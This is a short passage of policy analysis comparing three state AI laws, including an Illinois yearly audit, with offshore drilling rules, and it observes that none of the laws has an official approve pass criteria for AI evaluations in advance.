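Of these measures, Illinois's audit comes closest to requiring an outside reader, but a company could make several release decisions between yearly audits. Offshore drilling rules require a company to get the regulator's approval for its pass criteria before it tests a well. None of the three state laws gives an official the job of approving pass criteria for an AI evaluation.
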